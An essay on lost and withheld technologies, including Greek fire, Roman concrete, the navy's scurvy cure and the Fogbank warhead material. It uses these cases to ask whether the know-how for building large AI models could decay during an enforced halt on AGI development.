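# Lost and Suppressed Technologies, and Whether AI Know-How Could Be Forgotten

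## What it means for a technology to be lost, withheld or forgotten

A lost technology is one that people once made but that nobody can now make without rediscovering how. The usual example is Greek fire, the incendiary weapon of the Byzantine navy. Other technologies stayed in use but were known only to one government or company until outsiders worked them out. Both kinds of case bear on whether the knowledge needed to resume developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could disappear if development stopped. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some people want a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI.

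Whether AI know-how can be forgotten affects how long a halt on AI development could work. Know-how is the working ability to make something, as opposed to knowing that it exists or how it works in principle. If AI know-how lasts for decades, anyone who evades or outlasts a halt can pick up roughly where the field left off. If it decays, they have to relearn it first, so the halt keeps slowing them down even after enforcement has failed.

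### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it in papers, blueprints or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps could not be, so it passes mainly through practice and personal contact. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this distinction in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they gave the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain, and which no parent teaches from a list of instructions. They argued that textbook physics will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but that a skill is lost when the last people who have it die. For this reason, they thought the bomb could be "uninvented".

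*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, such as the ability to balance on a bike. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, as the rules of a language do.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how a gap in relational knowledge damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The Iranians had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to wreck a machine spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The technicians needed only a one-sentence instruction to wear fabric gloves,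 but the programme lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work before the engineers worked this out.

This sort of knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone writes it down. Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a single technician with the knack for it, but laboratories now buy a machine. So a technology may depend heavily on tacit knowledge when it is new and much less a generation later.

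Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge makes nuclear programmes fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably does not stop them. On that view, forgetting does little more than delay a technology, though delay may be the whole purpose of a halt.

### What people lose, where, and why

The word "lost" runs together several conditions. Matthijs Maas, in the essay *Technically Lost*, sorts them into types, which come to five things that can go missing:

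- The objects. The triremes of ancient Athens are gone, but modern builders have reconstructed the design.
- The memory that the technology existed. Craftsmen in the medieval Middle East ran a sophisticated block-printing industry between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. Later generations forgot it so completely that scholars learned of it only recently.
- The recipe. The Italian Egyptologist Girolamo Segato found a way to petrify body parts while keeping their texture and even their elasticity. Segato destroyed the notes and died soon afterwards, and nobody has worked out the method from the surviving specimens.
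- The understanding of how the objects worked or what they were for. The Romans left small hollow dodecahedra of copper alloy. A foundry could copy one tomorrow, and nobody knows its purpose.
- The capacity to produce. People may have the recipe and still lack the raw material, the factory or the practised hands.

One of these can be lost without the others. An order to destroy every advanced AI model would remove the objects but not the recipe. Maas also grades losses by depth, and two of the grades matter for a halt. A "senescent" technology is no longer produced, but people still understand it and could easily restart production. When a technology is "withered", people still understand the theory but have lost the tacit knowledge, and would need a long period of rebuilding before they could make it again. People who hope a halt would outlast its enforcement are hoping that AI development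 would wither in this sense.

Writers sometimes disagree about a case because they mean different things by "lost". Maas, asking about the original product, reports that smiths still cannot reliably reproduce Damascus steel, partly because the original ores, which contained traces of vanadium and other metals, have run out. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, in *We Rarely Lose Technology*, judges the same steel by what it could do. He treats it as lost for a time and since recovered, because modern metalworkers can produce the wavy pattern and the sharpness.

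A technology can also be lost in one place but kept elsewhere. The ancient Greeks had crossbows, yet the Byzantines of the twelfth century seem to have taken the crossbow for a new barbarian weapon, according to a survey by Beatrice Heuser that Maas quotes. This loss was local, and foreigners reintroduced the weapon. Global losses, in which nobody retains the know-how, are much rarer. Forgetting AI know-how locally would set one country back, but every would-be developer would have to redo the work only if it were forgotten globally.

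Fortier-Dubois reviewed almost every commonly cited case and concluded that a large, connected civilisation hardly ever loses technology. The genuine losses came from lone inventors like Segato, military secrecy, or lack of interest. Some technologies fall out of use because people no longer need them, like the "grave torpedo", an explosive that Americans put in coffins in the 1880s to deter body snatchers. Others are replaced by something better, though a few people usually keep using the old method, as hand spinners do in Bolivia.

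Any list of known cases understates the total, because nobody can count the technologies that people forgot without leaving a trace, which Maas calls "dark matter" losses. A halt would also not resemble any of these causes very closely, because it would impose disuse on people who still wanted the product and had no substitute for it. It might involve secrecy too, if governments restricted what researchers could publish, and fewer people would then have the knowledge. But cases in which everyone simply lost interest are poor guides to a technology that many would still be eager to build.

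### The technological completion conjecture

The most general reason for doubting that a halt could last is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

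In Bostrom's version, "effectively" allows for a world where research has practically stopped, even if a few enthusiasts go on tinkering. "Important basic capabilities" are things people can do, regardless of the device they use. The short definition in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits both phrases, so it makes a stronger claim than Bostrom did.

Bostrom argues that which projects people fund matters little in the long run. A neglected capability will either arrive by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. For AGI, this would mean that cheaper computing and better brain science, pursued for other reasons, gradually bring it within reach of a small group.

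He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues.

A halt raises the question of how much effort has to cease, and in which fields, before the conjecture's condition fails. If a halt covers only advanced AI, general scientific work continues, so the condition still holds and the conjecture implies that AGI will come eventually. If such a halt nevertheless lasted forever, the conjecture would be false in the second of Bostrom's ways. But if enforcers have to keep widening the halt, first to chip design and then to much of computer science and neuroscience, at some point effort will have ceased across many fields and the conjecture will no longer apply.

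Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that stopping all technological development would require something close to an end to inventive activity everywhere, which would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though limited restraint in especially dangerous directions can make sense. According to the 2009 paper, a lasting renunciation would require that enough people want it, that no country or underground movement remain able to carry on, and that nobody overturn it for tens of thousands of years. A thirty-year halt would still have to meet the first two requirements in some form, but not the third.

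Most examples of lost technology do not refute the conjecture. If people lose a technology and later recover it, they have obtained the capability, and a gap of several centuries does not matter because Bostrom set no deadline. If they never recover the technology but match it by other means, as napalm has matched Greek fire, they also have the capability. A counterexample would need to be an important capability that people once had and never regain or equal, however long research continues. Maas's closing list of technologies that are still lost, and arguably unequalled, contains only the Electronium, an early electronic machine for composing music.

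The missing deadline also makes the conjecture less useful to anyone planning a halt, since it fits equally well with AGI returning after five years or after five hundred. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent," which contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it seems to. Bostrom allows that people might forget a dangerous discovery, but expects them to find it again once research resumes. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people could reinvent nuclear weapons, but think this would be much harder than is commonly supposed. The remaining disagreement between Bostrom and the other two is largely about how long reinvention takes.

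### What building a large AI model takes

What it would mean to forget AI depends on what knowledge there is to forget. The leading systems are neural networks, programs governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a language model begins with random weights. The program takes in a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world. The idea consists of this procedure and the knowledge that it works. Dennis makes the same point about the bomb, since later builders, unlike the first, know that it is possible.

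Published methods describe how to carry out the idea, including how to lay out the network, how large to make each adjustment, and how to balance model size against the amount of text. Code turns these methods into working programs. The data is text that engineers have to collect, filter and mix. Chips do the arithmetic, and a large training run needs thousands of them working together for weeks or months.

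The remaining ingredient is practical skill at managing the training run. A big model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it, along with the data, across many chips that must constantly exchange results. One failed part can stop the whole run, so engineers save a snapshot, or checkpoint, at intervals and restart from the latest one. But if the checkpoint holds the weights and omits the running record that the training program uses to size its adjustments, the error will jump when the run resumes.

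Research papers leave out much of this. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, criticizes published reports for showing only what worked and omitting the night-time debugging and sudden spikes in error. Lewis Tunstall, a co-author of the playbook, adds in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the important decisions never reach the final paper.

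Much of this is what Collins calls relational knowledge, like the centrifuge gloves, and practitioners are writing it down. The Decoder reports that another free Hugging Face manual, of nearly 100 pages, draws on more than 4,000 experiments using up to 512 chips. Foreman's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches pretraining at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large model. It spends about half an hour on starting a run and an hour on keeping it going. Manuals and courses reduce the tacit knowledge but don't eliminate it. The largest companies train on far more than 512 chips and have commercial reasons to keep what they learn secret.

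Each of these layers could disappear at its own rate. The idea is in so many books and known to so many people that only a general collapse would erase it. Papers and code exist in countless copies, although old code stops running as the software and hardware around it change. Data is less secure than it looks. A server failure at MySpace in 2019 destroyed more than 50 million files, and many links to web pages stop working every year. Chips wear out, and replacing them requires an industry with its own know-how. Skill begins to fade when the people who have it change jobs, and is gone when the last of them dies, unless they have taught someone else or built it into tools. Finished weights differ from these layers because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how to train another.

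Estimating how long a halt would remain effective requires evidence on three quantities. The first is how often people lose know-how that many of them hold and some still want to use. The second is how fast know-how decays once work stops, whether over months, a career or several generations. The third is how long rebuilding takes for people who know the technology is possible and still have some of the old papers, code and machines.

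## Historical cases: Greek fire, Roman concrete and the cure for scurvy

People often cite Greek fire, Roman concrete and the cure for scurvy as examples of forgotten know-how. They are worth comparing because very different groups held the knowledge. A small circle in one city guarded Greek fire. Builders across the Roman Empire made concrete, and a handbook on it has survived. The British navy had its cure for scurvy in print and aboard its ships, but still lost the ability to prevent the disease.

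### Greek fire

The chronicler Theophanes wrote that an architect named Kallinikos fled from Syria to the Byzantines in the early 670s and made a "naval fire" that burned Arab ships with their crews. Soldiers had already been using burning pitch and sulphur for centuries. Kokoszko and Leszka note in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire* that Theophanes leaves it unclear whether Kallinikos invented a new mixture, a new way of firing it, or both.

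No Byzantine recipe survives, so scholars have had to infer the ingredients from descriptions. Nobody has found evidence of saltpetre in Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century, which weakens the once-common theory that it was the main ingredient. That theory would make Greek fire an ancestor of gunpowder and explain the thunder and smoke that witnesses reported. Quicklime, another proposed ingredient, heats up violently in contact with water, but Byzantine writers describe the fire working without water, and modern experiments suggest that quicklime would do little in the open sea.

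Haldon (2006), in *'Greek fire' revisited*, reports wide agreement that the weapon used petroleum. The Byzantines could collect crude oil where it seeped from the ground near the Black Sea, and one of their names for the weapon, Median fire, resembles an old name for crude oil, Median oil. They probably added resin to make the oil thicker and stickier. Even gathering the oil may have taken know-how, because its most flammable parts evaporate once it reaches the surface, and the rest becomes thick and hard to light. Haldon and a co-author, Maurice Byrne, reasoned that the Byzantines must have learned to collect it before this happened.

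The mixture was only part of the weapon. In the reconstruction that most of this work supports, the crew heated the oil in an airtight container over a brazier, and a pump called a *siphon* raised the pressure. They released the oil through a swivelling nozzle and lit it at the mouth. The crew had to know how hot the oil should get and when to open the valve, because a sealed tank of hot oil can explode. No surviving account mentions such an accident. Kokoszko and Leszka take this as a sign of good shields and well-trained crews, but it could also mean that the device worked differently. The historian Th. Korres has argued that there was no pump and that the Byzantines catapulted clay pots of the liquid.

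A 2006 HistoryNet article by Bruce Heydt suggests that the Byzantines divided knowledge of Greek fire. Chemists could make the liquid but did not know how to heat and pressurise it. Engineers understood the projectors but not the ships that carried them, and commanders used whatever the emperor supplied. According to tradition, only the emperor's family and the descendants of Kallinikos knew the whole process. That is probably legend, and much of the rest is inference from how well the secret was kept.

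The most quoted evidence of secrecy comes from *De administrando Imperio* (English edition 1985), a manual of statecraft that the emperor Constantine VII Porphyrogenitus wrote for his son in the tenth century. If foreigners ask for the liquid fire, the son is to reply that an angel revealed it to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor. The angel ordered that only Christians make it, only in their capital, and that they never send it or teach it to another nation. According to the manual, Constantine the Great then had curses inscribed on the altar against anyone who gave it away. It also says that a military governor once handed some over for a large bribe, and that fire from heaven consumed him as he was about to enter a church.

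In context, this passage is a script for refusing awkward requests. Just before it, the emperor tells his son to refuse requests for imperial robes and crowns by saying that an angel delivered those too, and just after it he gives him an excuse for refusing foreign marriages. The passage is good evidence that foreigners kept asking for the weapon and that the court did not want to share it, but much weaker evidence of how the Byzantines guarded the recipe among themselves. If there is any truth in the tale of the governor, a sample did get out.

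Samples certainly got out in 812, when the Bulgarians captured the Black Sea port of Mesembria and found 36 siphons and a considerable quantity of the liquid. The Bulgarian historian G. N. Nikolov has cautiously suggested that they learned the secret this way. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, for several reasons:

- The projectors came from warships and were probably too cumbersome for use on land, and the Bulgarians had no navy.
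- Without instructions or an expert, the captors would not have known the right temperature or pressure.
- The port probably held only ready-made liquid, and there is no sign that anyone there knew how to make more. By inspecting it the Bulgarians might have recognised the main ingredients, but not the proportions.
- No source records the Bulgarians using anything like it until a siege at least 174 years later, and even then the weapon may have been something else.

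The last point is the most persuasive, because an army that could use such a weapon would presumably have done so sooner. The Bulgarians had the machines and a supply of Greek fire, but they lacked the skill to operate the machines or make more Greek fire.

Some modern scholars think the Arabs learned to use Greek fire in the 830s, allegedly from a Byzantine officer in Sicily called Euphemios. A ninth-century Latin manuscript describes Saracens who set a copper vessel over a furnace at the front of a ship and sprayed its contents at the enemy through a bronze tube. It names naphtha as an ingredient. If that account is accurate, the Arabs had the weapon long before the Byzantines lost it.

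Nobody knows when the Byzantines lost Greek fire. The historian Alex Roland, in *Secrecy, technology, and war* (reprinted 2017), writes that it helped defend the empire from 678 to 1204. Yet according to HistoryNet, he has also suggested that usurpers in a palace coup between 685 and 717 killed the only people who knew the secret. That is hard to reconcile with accounts of Byzantine ships burning a Rus fleet in 941 and threatening another Rus army on the Danube in 971, unless the later fire was a substitute. Heydt thinks the secret was lost by the twelfth century, when the princess Anna Komnene described the fire in terms too vague to be a real recipe.

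Kokoszko and Leszka find that mentions of Greek fire become gradually rarer only around the Fourth Crusade, which sacked Constantinople in 1204. By then the fleet mattered less, and the empire had been losing access to the regions that supplied the ingredients. The weapon had also never been as good as its reputation. It had a short range and needed favourable weather, and enemies learned to keep their distance and to protect their ships with hides soaked in vinegar. An article from Southern Cross University dates the weapon's end to the fall of the empire in 1453.

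These dates span more than seven centuries, which makes it impossible to tell what caused the loss. The Byzantines may have forgotten the recipe and had to stop using a weapon they still wanted, in which case secrecy destroyed the technology. Or they may have run short of oil and ships, stopped using the weapon, and then forgotten the recipe because nobody needed it. In that case, secrecy only ensured that nobody outside could preserve it.

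In 2002 Haldon helped a British television team to build the pump-driven version. The engineers could not seal the bronze tank well enough even with modern welding, so they moved the pump between the tank and the nozzle. In *Let Slip the Cogs of War*, Thacker (2003) reports that the flamethrower leaked alarmingly but incinerated a small boat with burning crude oil, far surpassing the team's expectations. Its flame exceeded 1,000°C and reached about 15 metres. The team also used a catapult to throw glass balls filled with a mixture of fuel and mayonnaise, which did no damage. This was hardly a fair test of Korres's theory, because nobody thinks the Byzantines used that mixture.

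The experiment showed that Byzantine craftsmen could have made a weapon of this kind, but not that they made this one. It also suggests that the missing recipe matters little to anyone who only wants the effect. A small team with a medieval picture, some scattered descriptions and a supply of crude oil built a working ship-mounted flamethrower while making a television programme. But they knew far more about metal, pressure and petroleum than anyone in 1300, and they also knew that such a weapon had existed. People trying to resume AI development after a halt would have both advantages.

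Greek fire is evidence that a state can lose know-how it confines to a few people in one place, and that outsiders may fail to recover it even from captured equipment. The case offers little guidance about know-how that thousands of people hold in rival companies and countries.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders made concrete by binding rubble with a mortar of lime and, in the best work, pozzolana, a volcanic ash common around Naples. The Pantheon's dome weighs 4,535 tonnes and has stood for almost 2,000 years without steel reinforcement. Because many modern concrete structures start to crumble after a few decades, people often conclude that the Romans knew a secret that later generations forgot.

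The architect Vitruvius described the materials for Roman concrete in the first century BC, and the information stayed available because scribes kept copying his treatise through the Middle Ages. For structures in the sea, he specified two parts volcanic ash to one part lime. He told builders to slake the lime before making mortar. Slaking means soaking quicklime in water until the violent reaction ends and leaves a soft, safe putty.

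The use of Roman concrete declined. Étienne Fortier-Dubois's *We Rarely Lose Technology* suggests that volcanic ash became hard to obtain in the early Middle Ages because trade routes were less safe. Medieval masons still used plenty of mortar, notably in cathedrals, so the idea of a liquid that sets into stone never disappeared. But they stopped building on the Roman scale with the Roman ingredients, and because few patrons could pay for buildings like the Pantheon, they had little occasion to keep up the skill.

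Recent research suggests that the builders put quicklime straight into the mortar mix and let it react there, a step that Vitruvius's instructions do not convey. In *Hot mixing* (2023), Seymour, Maragh and colleagues studied mortar from the ancient city wall of Privernum, south-east of Rome. Roman mortar often contains small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers tended to attribute to careless mixing. The team examined the lumps with electron microscopes and with X-ray and laser techniques that identify minerals, and concluded that the lumps had formed at high temperature as the quicklime reacted in the mix.

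They argue that the lumps help the concrete repair itself. When water seeps into a crack, it dissolves calcium from a lump, and the calcium then recrystallises and fills the crack. To test this, the researchers made concrete with and without quicklime, cracked the samples and ran water through the cracks, which were about half a millimetre wide. The cracks in the quicklime samples sealed within weeks, but water kept flowing through the others.

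This work had a weak point, since it inferred a building method from a finished wall. Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who led the research, later tested the inference at Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 had buried a house during construction. His team published the results in 2025. The team sampled heaps of dry material that the builders had left beside the walls, as well as an unfinished wall, finished walls and repairs. One heap contained quicklime already mixed with volcanic ash but not yet with water. The researchers also measured isotopes, variants of the same element with different masses, to distinguish lime that had reacted in the mix from lime that builders had slaked first. The evidence again pointed to hot mixing.

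This contradicts the usual reading of Vitruvius, though there are ways to reconcile the two. Vitruvius wrote about a century before the eruption, and methods may have changed. Builders may have kept slaked lime for other jobs, such as plaster. Masic has suggested that modern readers may have misunderstood Vitruvius, who does mention heat in connection with the mixture. One house in one town is also too little evidence to establish what builders did across an empire. But if hot mixing was normal, a medieval mason who faithfully followed the best surviving handbook would have made a sound mortar without one of the best properties of the Roman kind. The mason would have had no way of noticing, because the difference shows up only after years of cracking.

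Roman concrete seems more durable than it was partly because visitors to Rome see only the buildings that did not fall down. Pliny the Elder complained in the first century that buildings in the city collapsed mainly because builders stole the lime and laid the stones without proper mortar. Comparison with modern concrete is also misleading, because most modern structures contain steel, which lets them span wide gaps and carry heavy loads but eventually rusts and cracks the concrete around it. Fortier-Dubois adds that engineers know how to make concrete last much longer, but that clients usually choose cheaper kinds that last 30 or 40 years.

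Fortier-Dubois says Roman concrete was "not really" lost. Matthijs Maas's *Technically Lost* lists it both among technologies that people lost and later rediscovered and, with a hedge, among those whose workings remain obscure but which people have since equalled. These accounts are compatible if we separate the capability from the method. Builders never entirely lost the ability to make mortar that sets under water. The engineer John Smeaton, for example, was using Italian volcanic ash for the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, and in the nineteenth century Portland cement gave builders a strong material that did not need the ash. But the exact Roman procedure seems to have gone unrecognised until 2023, despite a surviving text and thousands of standing examples.

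Roman concrete tells us more than Greek fire about how long know-how lasts after work stops, because so many people once knew how to make it. They lost that knowledge after the large projects ended, without any secrecy or ban. But later builders only needed good concrete, and they found another way to make it more than a century before anyone worked out the Roman method.

### The cure for scurvy

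Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. After weeks or months without fresh food, a person's gums swell and bleed, old wounds reopen, and eventually the person dies. On the long voyages of the eighteenth century, scurvy could kill more sailors than battle.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them all the same basic diet, and divided them into pairs. Each pair received a different daily supplement: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a medicinal paste, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was almost fit for duty and the other was recovering well. Lind published the result in 1753.

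Lind did not understand why the fruit had worked. Nobody yet thought that a disease could come from something missing in food, and Lind blamed damp air and poor digestion as well as diet. He also recommended preserving the juice by heating it into a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin. The Admiralty did not order regular supplies of lemon juice until 1795, and Maas dates the established practice to 1799. After that, scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

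In about 1860 the navy replaced the Mediterranean lemons it had been buying with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons, and storing the juice and exposing it to air destroyed a good part of that. The change seemed trivial at the time because people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and those who thought that acid prevented scurvy could reasonably expect limes, which are at least as sour, to work just as well.

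Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages, and sailors now reached port and ate fresh food before scurvy had time to develop. The juice was seriously tested only on long polar expeditions. When scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 that had brought lime juice, some doctors began to doubt that juice had ever been a cure. The rival theory that poisons in badly preserved meat caused scurvy gained ground. Captain Scott's first Antarctic expedition, of 1901–04, was careful with its tinned food but still had an outbreak, which cleared up when the men ate fresh seal meat.

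The recovery began by accident in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, fed guinea pigs grain to produce a different disease, beriberi, and the animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, unlike most mammals, cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers now had a quick way to test which foods prevented scurvy. During the First World War, Harriette Chick and colleagues in London used animal tests and found that fresh lime juice was roughly a quarter as potent as lemon juice. Alice Henderson Smith worked out from naval records that the "lime juice" that had protected sailors in the early nineteenth century had mostly come from lemons. Chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930.

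Lind's book and the Admiralty's orders had been available throughout, and demand continued, since the navy went on buying and issuing juice for decades. But the navy had no correct explanation of why the juice worked, so it could not tell a harmless change from a ruinous one. The case therefore fits awkwardly into the division between explicit and tacit knowledge. The fact that the fruit had to be lemons was easy to write down, and people had more or less done so, but they did not know it was crucial.

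This happened only because people changed an ingredient in a recipe they did not understand and no longer found out whether the result worked. Deep learning easily meets the first condition, because many of its methods rest on trial and error, and engineers often cannot explain why one setting works better than another. Anyone restarting it after a long halt, with different chips and software, would have to change many parts of the method at once. The second condition is less likely to hold, because error measurements usually reveal within days that a training run has gone wrong, whereas the navy's juice could be ineffective for years without anybody falling ill.

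The loss was also only partial. Sailors elsewhere and many polar travellers knew that fresh food cured scurvy. The British navy relearned this after about half a century, once someone had a test that produced results in weeks.

### How often do people lose a technology for good?

Three famous cases cannot show how common such losses are. That requires a survey, and the few surveys that exist have found very little permanent loss.

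The writer Kevin Kelly made the boldest claim. Maas recounts that Kelly said on American public radio in 2011 that no kind of technology had ever gone globally extinct. In the book *What Technology Wants*, Kelly argued that someone, somewhere, almost always still makes a technology thought to be dead. Burma is full of ox carts, people weave baskets all over Africa, and enthusiasts keep up many other old crafts for pleasure or ritual. Members of the public tried to prove Kelly wrong by proposing eight-track tape players, radium suppositories, the plank that Roman sailors used for boarding enemy ships, and the memory devices in 1950s jukeboxes, but someone found that each one still existed in some form.

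That result is impressive, but the test was easy to pass. By Kelly's standard, a technology survives if anybody makes it now, so a craft that vanished for 300 years before a hobbyist revived it counts as a survivor. For a halt, those 300 years would be what mattered. A few enthusiasts can also keep an ox cart going, while a large AI model needs a supply of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. And the challengers could only nominate technologies they had heard of, which usually means somebody had left a description good enough to copy.

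Fortier-Dubois's main conclusion in his survey is that large connected societies hardly ever lose technology. His explanation is that important technologies tend to leave documents, or objects that people can take apart and copy. When a loss does last, he thinks it is usually because nobody cares enough to reverse it. He makes an exception for small isolated groups such as the aboriginal Tasmanians, but partly takes this back by suggesting that they too had stopped caring about the tools they lost.

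This explanation is plausible for coffin explosives, but Fortier-Dubois applies it so widely that it becomes hard to refute. He writes that people in the backwaters of post-Roman Europe may have lost good cement because they "had more pressing concerns", which could be said of nearly any society that loses a technology. It could even be said of a village that wanted a harbour but had neither ash nor masons. Scurvy is a better test because the demand for a cure never went away, and about fifty years of its history count against his explanation.

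Fortier-Dubois also doesn't count skill alone as technology, so his survey finds fewer losses than one that included it would. Leopold and Rudolf Blaschka, German glassmakers, made models of flowers and sea creatures so lifelike that people suspected a secret technique. He thinks they had none and were just very good at working glass. He concedes that perhaps nobody alive could match them, but leaves them off his list because someone who cared enough could presumably become as good. He may well be right, but this sort of skill is what MacKenzie and Spinardi meant by tacit knowledge, and the argument about uninvention concerns how long it takes to become that good again.

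Maas's list is more careful because it grades losses instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Maas first removes "memory mirages", which people never had, such as the flexible glass that a Roman inventor supposedly showed to the emperor Tiberius and the heat ray with which Archimedes supposedly burned ships. He then sets aside things that people stopped using but could easily make again, such as siege towers. "Prodigal" technologies were lost and later recovered or reinvented. "Obsolete enigmas", such as Greek fire, remain mysterious, but people have since matched what they did. The Electronium is the only technology left after this sorting.

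That final count depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. Earlier in the same essay, Maas gives Segato's method of petrifying corpses as the standard example of a genuine loss, but he leaves it out of the closing list. He also lists Damascus steel as both a prodigal and an enigma. The count of one is therefore a matter of classification rather than a measurement, though a remainder of two or three would still be tiny and wouldn't change the general picture much.

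The prodigal technologies are more useful than the others for judging a halt, because they give some idea of how long a gap can last. Maas reports that the cities of the Indus Valley had large-scale sanitation that nobody matched until the Romans, some 2,500 years later. People in the Middle East largely gave up wheeled transport between the fifth and the nineteenth centuries. More recent gaps look shorter. Maas quotes the historian of warfare Beatrice Heuser, who notes that inventors devised percussion-fused hand grenades in 1861 and again in 1905, and submarines in 1776, 1797 and 1879.

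These intervals are only a rough guide to how hard it is to recover a lost technology. In some of them nobody was trying, so they reflect a lack of interest more than difficulty. The Middle Eastern case, for example, may largely reflect the availability of camels. In others, later inventors may have known that an earlier version existed, which would have made the task easier. None of the intervals shows how long a determined, well-funded group would have needed.

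### What the lists leave out

None of these surveys can include Maas's "dark matter" losses, the ones that left no trace. The anonymous essay *How Humanity Forgot More Than It Ever Knew* makes this objection most forcefully. It also argues that modern knowledge looks secure only because the networks that preserve it are too new to have failed yet.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, and the forgotten block-printing industry of the medieval Middle East shows that it can apply to a whole industry. If a few more scraps of printed paper had rotted, no list of lost technologies would include it. A technique is most likely to vanish without a trace if it used perishable materials and people taught it by word of mouth. That describes a great deal of medicine, cooking, weaving and woodwork, and much less stone building or metalwork. The surviving record therefore over-represents technologies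 that left durable objects, which later investigators need to work out a lost method.

We still can't estimate the number of invisible losses, because the record would be equally blank whether people had lost thousands of important techniques or almost none. Fortier-Dubois could reasonably add that a technique with large effects would probably have left some trace, in what people built or how many people a region could feed, so the invisible losses are likely to be minor on average. Legends such as flexible glass also lead people to count losses that never happened, and writers who enjoy a mystery have good reason to keep repeating them.

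The argument about modern networks is harder to assess. Electronic communication has existed for less than two centuries, and mass digital storage for only a few decades, so their record of preserving know-how is short compared with the gaps in Maas's list. Still, there is reason to expect them to do better than a single library or a family of craftsmen, because they hold copies in many places, and a fire or a coup in one city cannot destroy them all. However, they protect papers and code far better than they protect the judgement of the people who used them.

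A less biased method would start with a list of things people could make at a certain date and track whether people could still make each one later. This is rarely possible for ancient history, because nobody drew up such a list, but it is sometimes possible for modern industry. When a factory closes, its owners often know what it made, when it stopped and who worked there. If someone later orders the same product, as the American government did with the warhead material Fogbank, historians can see what the files left out.

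## Modern industry: production skills lost within decades

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, used on the US Navy's Trident submarine missiles. The government made it in the 1980s, closed the plant, and wanted the material again about ten years later. The best public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a summary of a classified audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. We can use it to date the loss and work out the cost of the recovery, which is impossible for Greek fire.

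### Fogbank

The United States made Fogbank at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By the early 1990s it had finished building the warheads that used Fogbank, so officials ended production and dismantled the facility that made it. Nobody was planning to refurbish the W76 at the time. The country had also stopped testing nuclear weapons and developing new designs, and it later decided to keep the old warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years by replacing aging parts.

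When the W76 programme began in 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, recognised Fogbank as one of its biggest risks. According to GAO, the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant for test batches remained.

NNSA therefore expected to have to relearn the process. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. None of this went as intended:

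- The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied.
- NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons. It paid for more work in 2004, which revealed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but it never did as much as it had planned.
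- NNSA dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident of doing so again. The Navy also preferred the original, which had a record of successful nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave identically.

NNSA should not have relied on that confidence. GAO points out that NNSA had already warned, in its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, that past success in making something does not guarantee that it can be made again.

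In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished W76 was due, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for all its laboratories and plants, but still finished the first warhead a year late, in September 2008.

Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the W76's nuclear components, explained the failure in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the original staff were unavailable, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. Their product failed because it was purer than the old Fogbank. The old purification method had left behind an impurity that the material needed to work as intended.

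The original makers had never controlled the impurity or tested for it, because they did not know it mattered. They also had some of the same production failures as the new team, so they probably made good batches without fully understanding why. After tracing the problem, the new team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it as a separate step, and monitored the amount.

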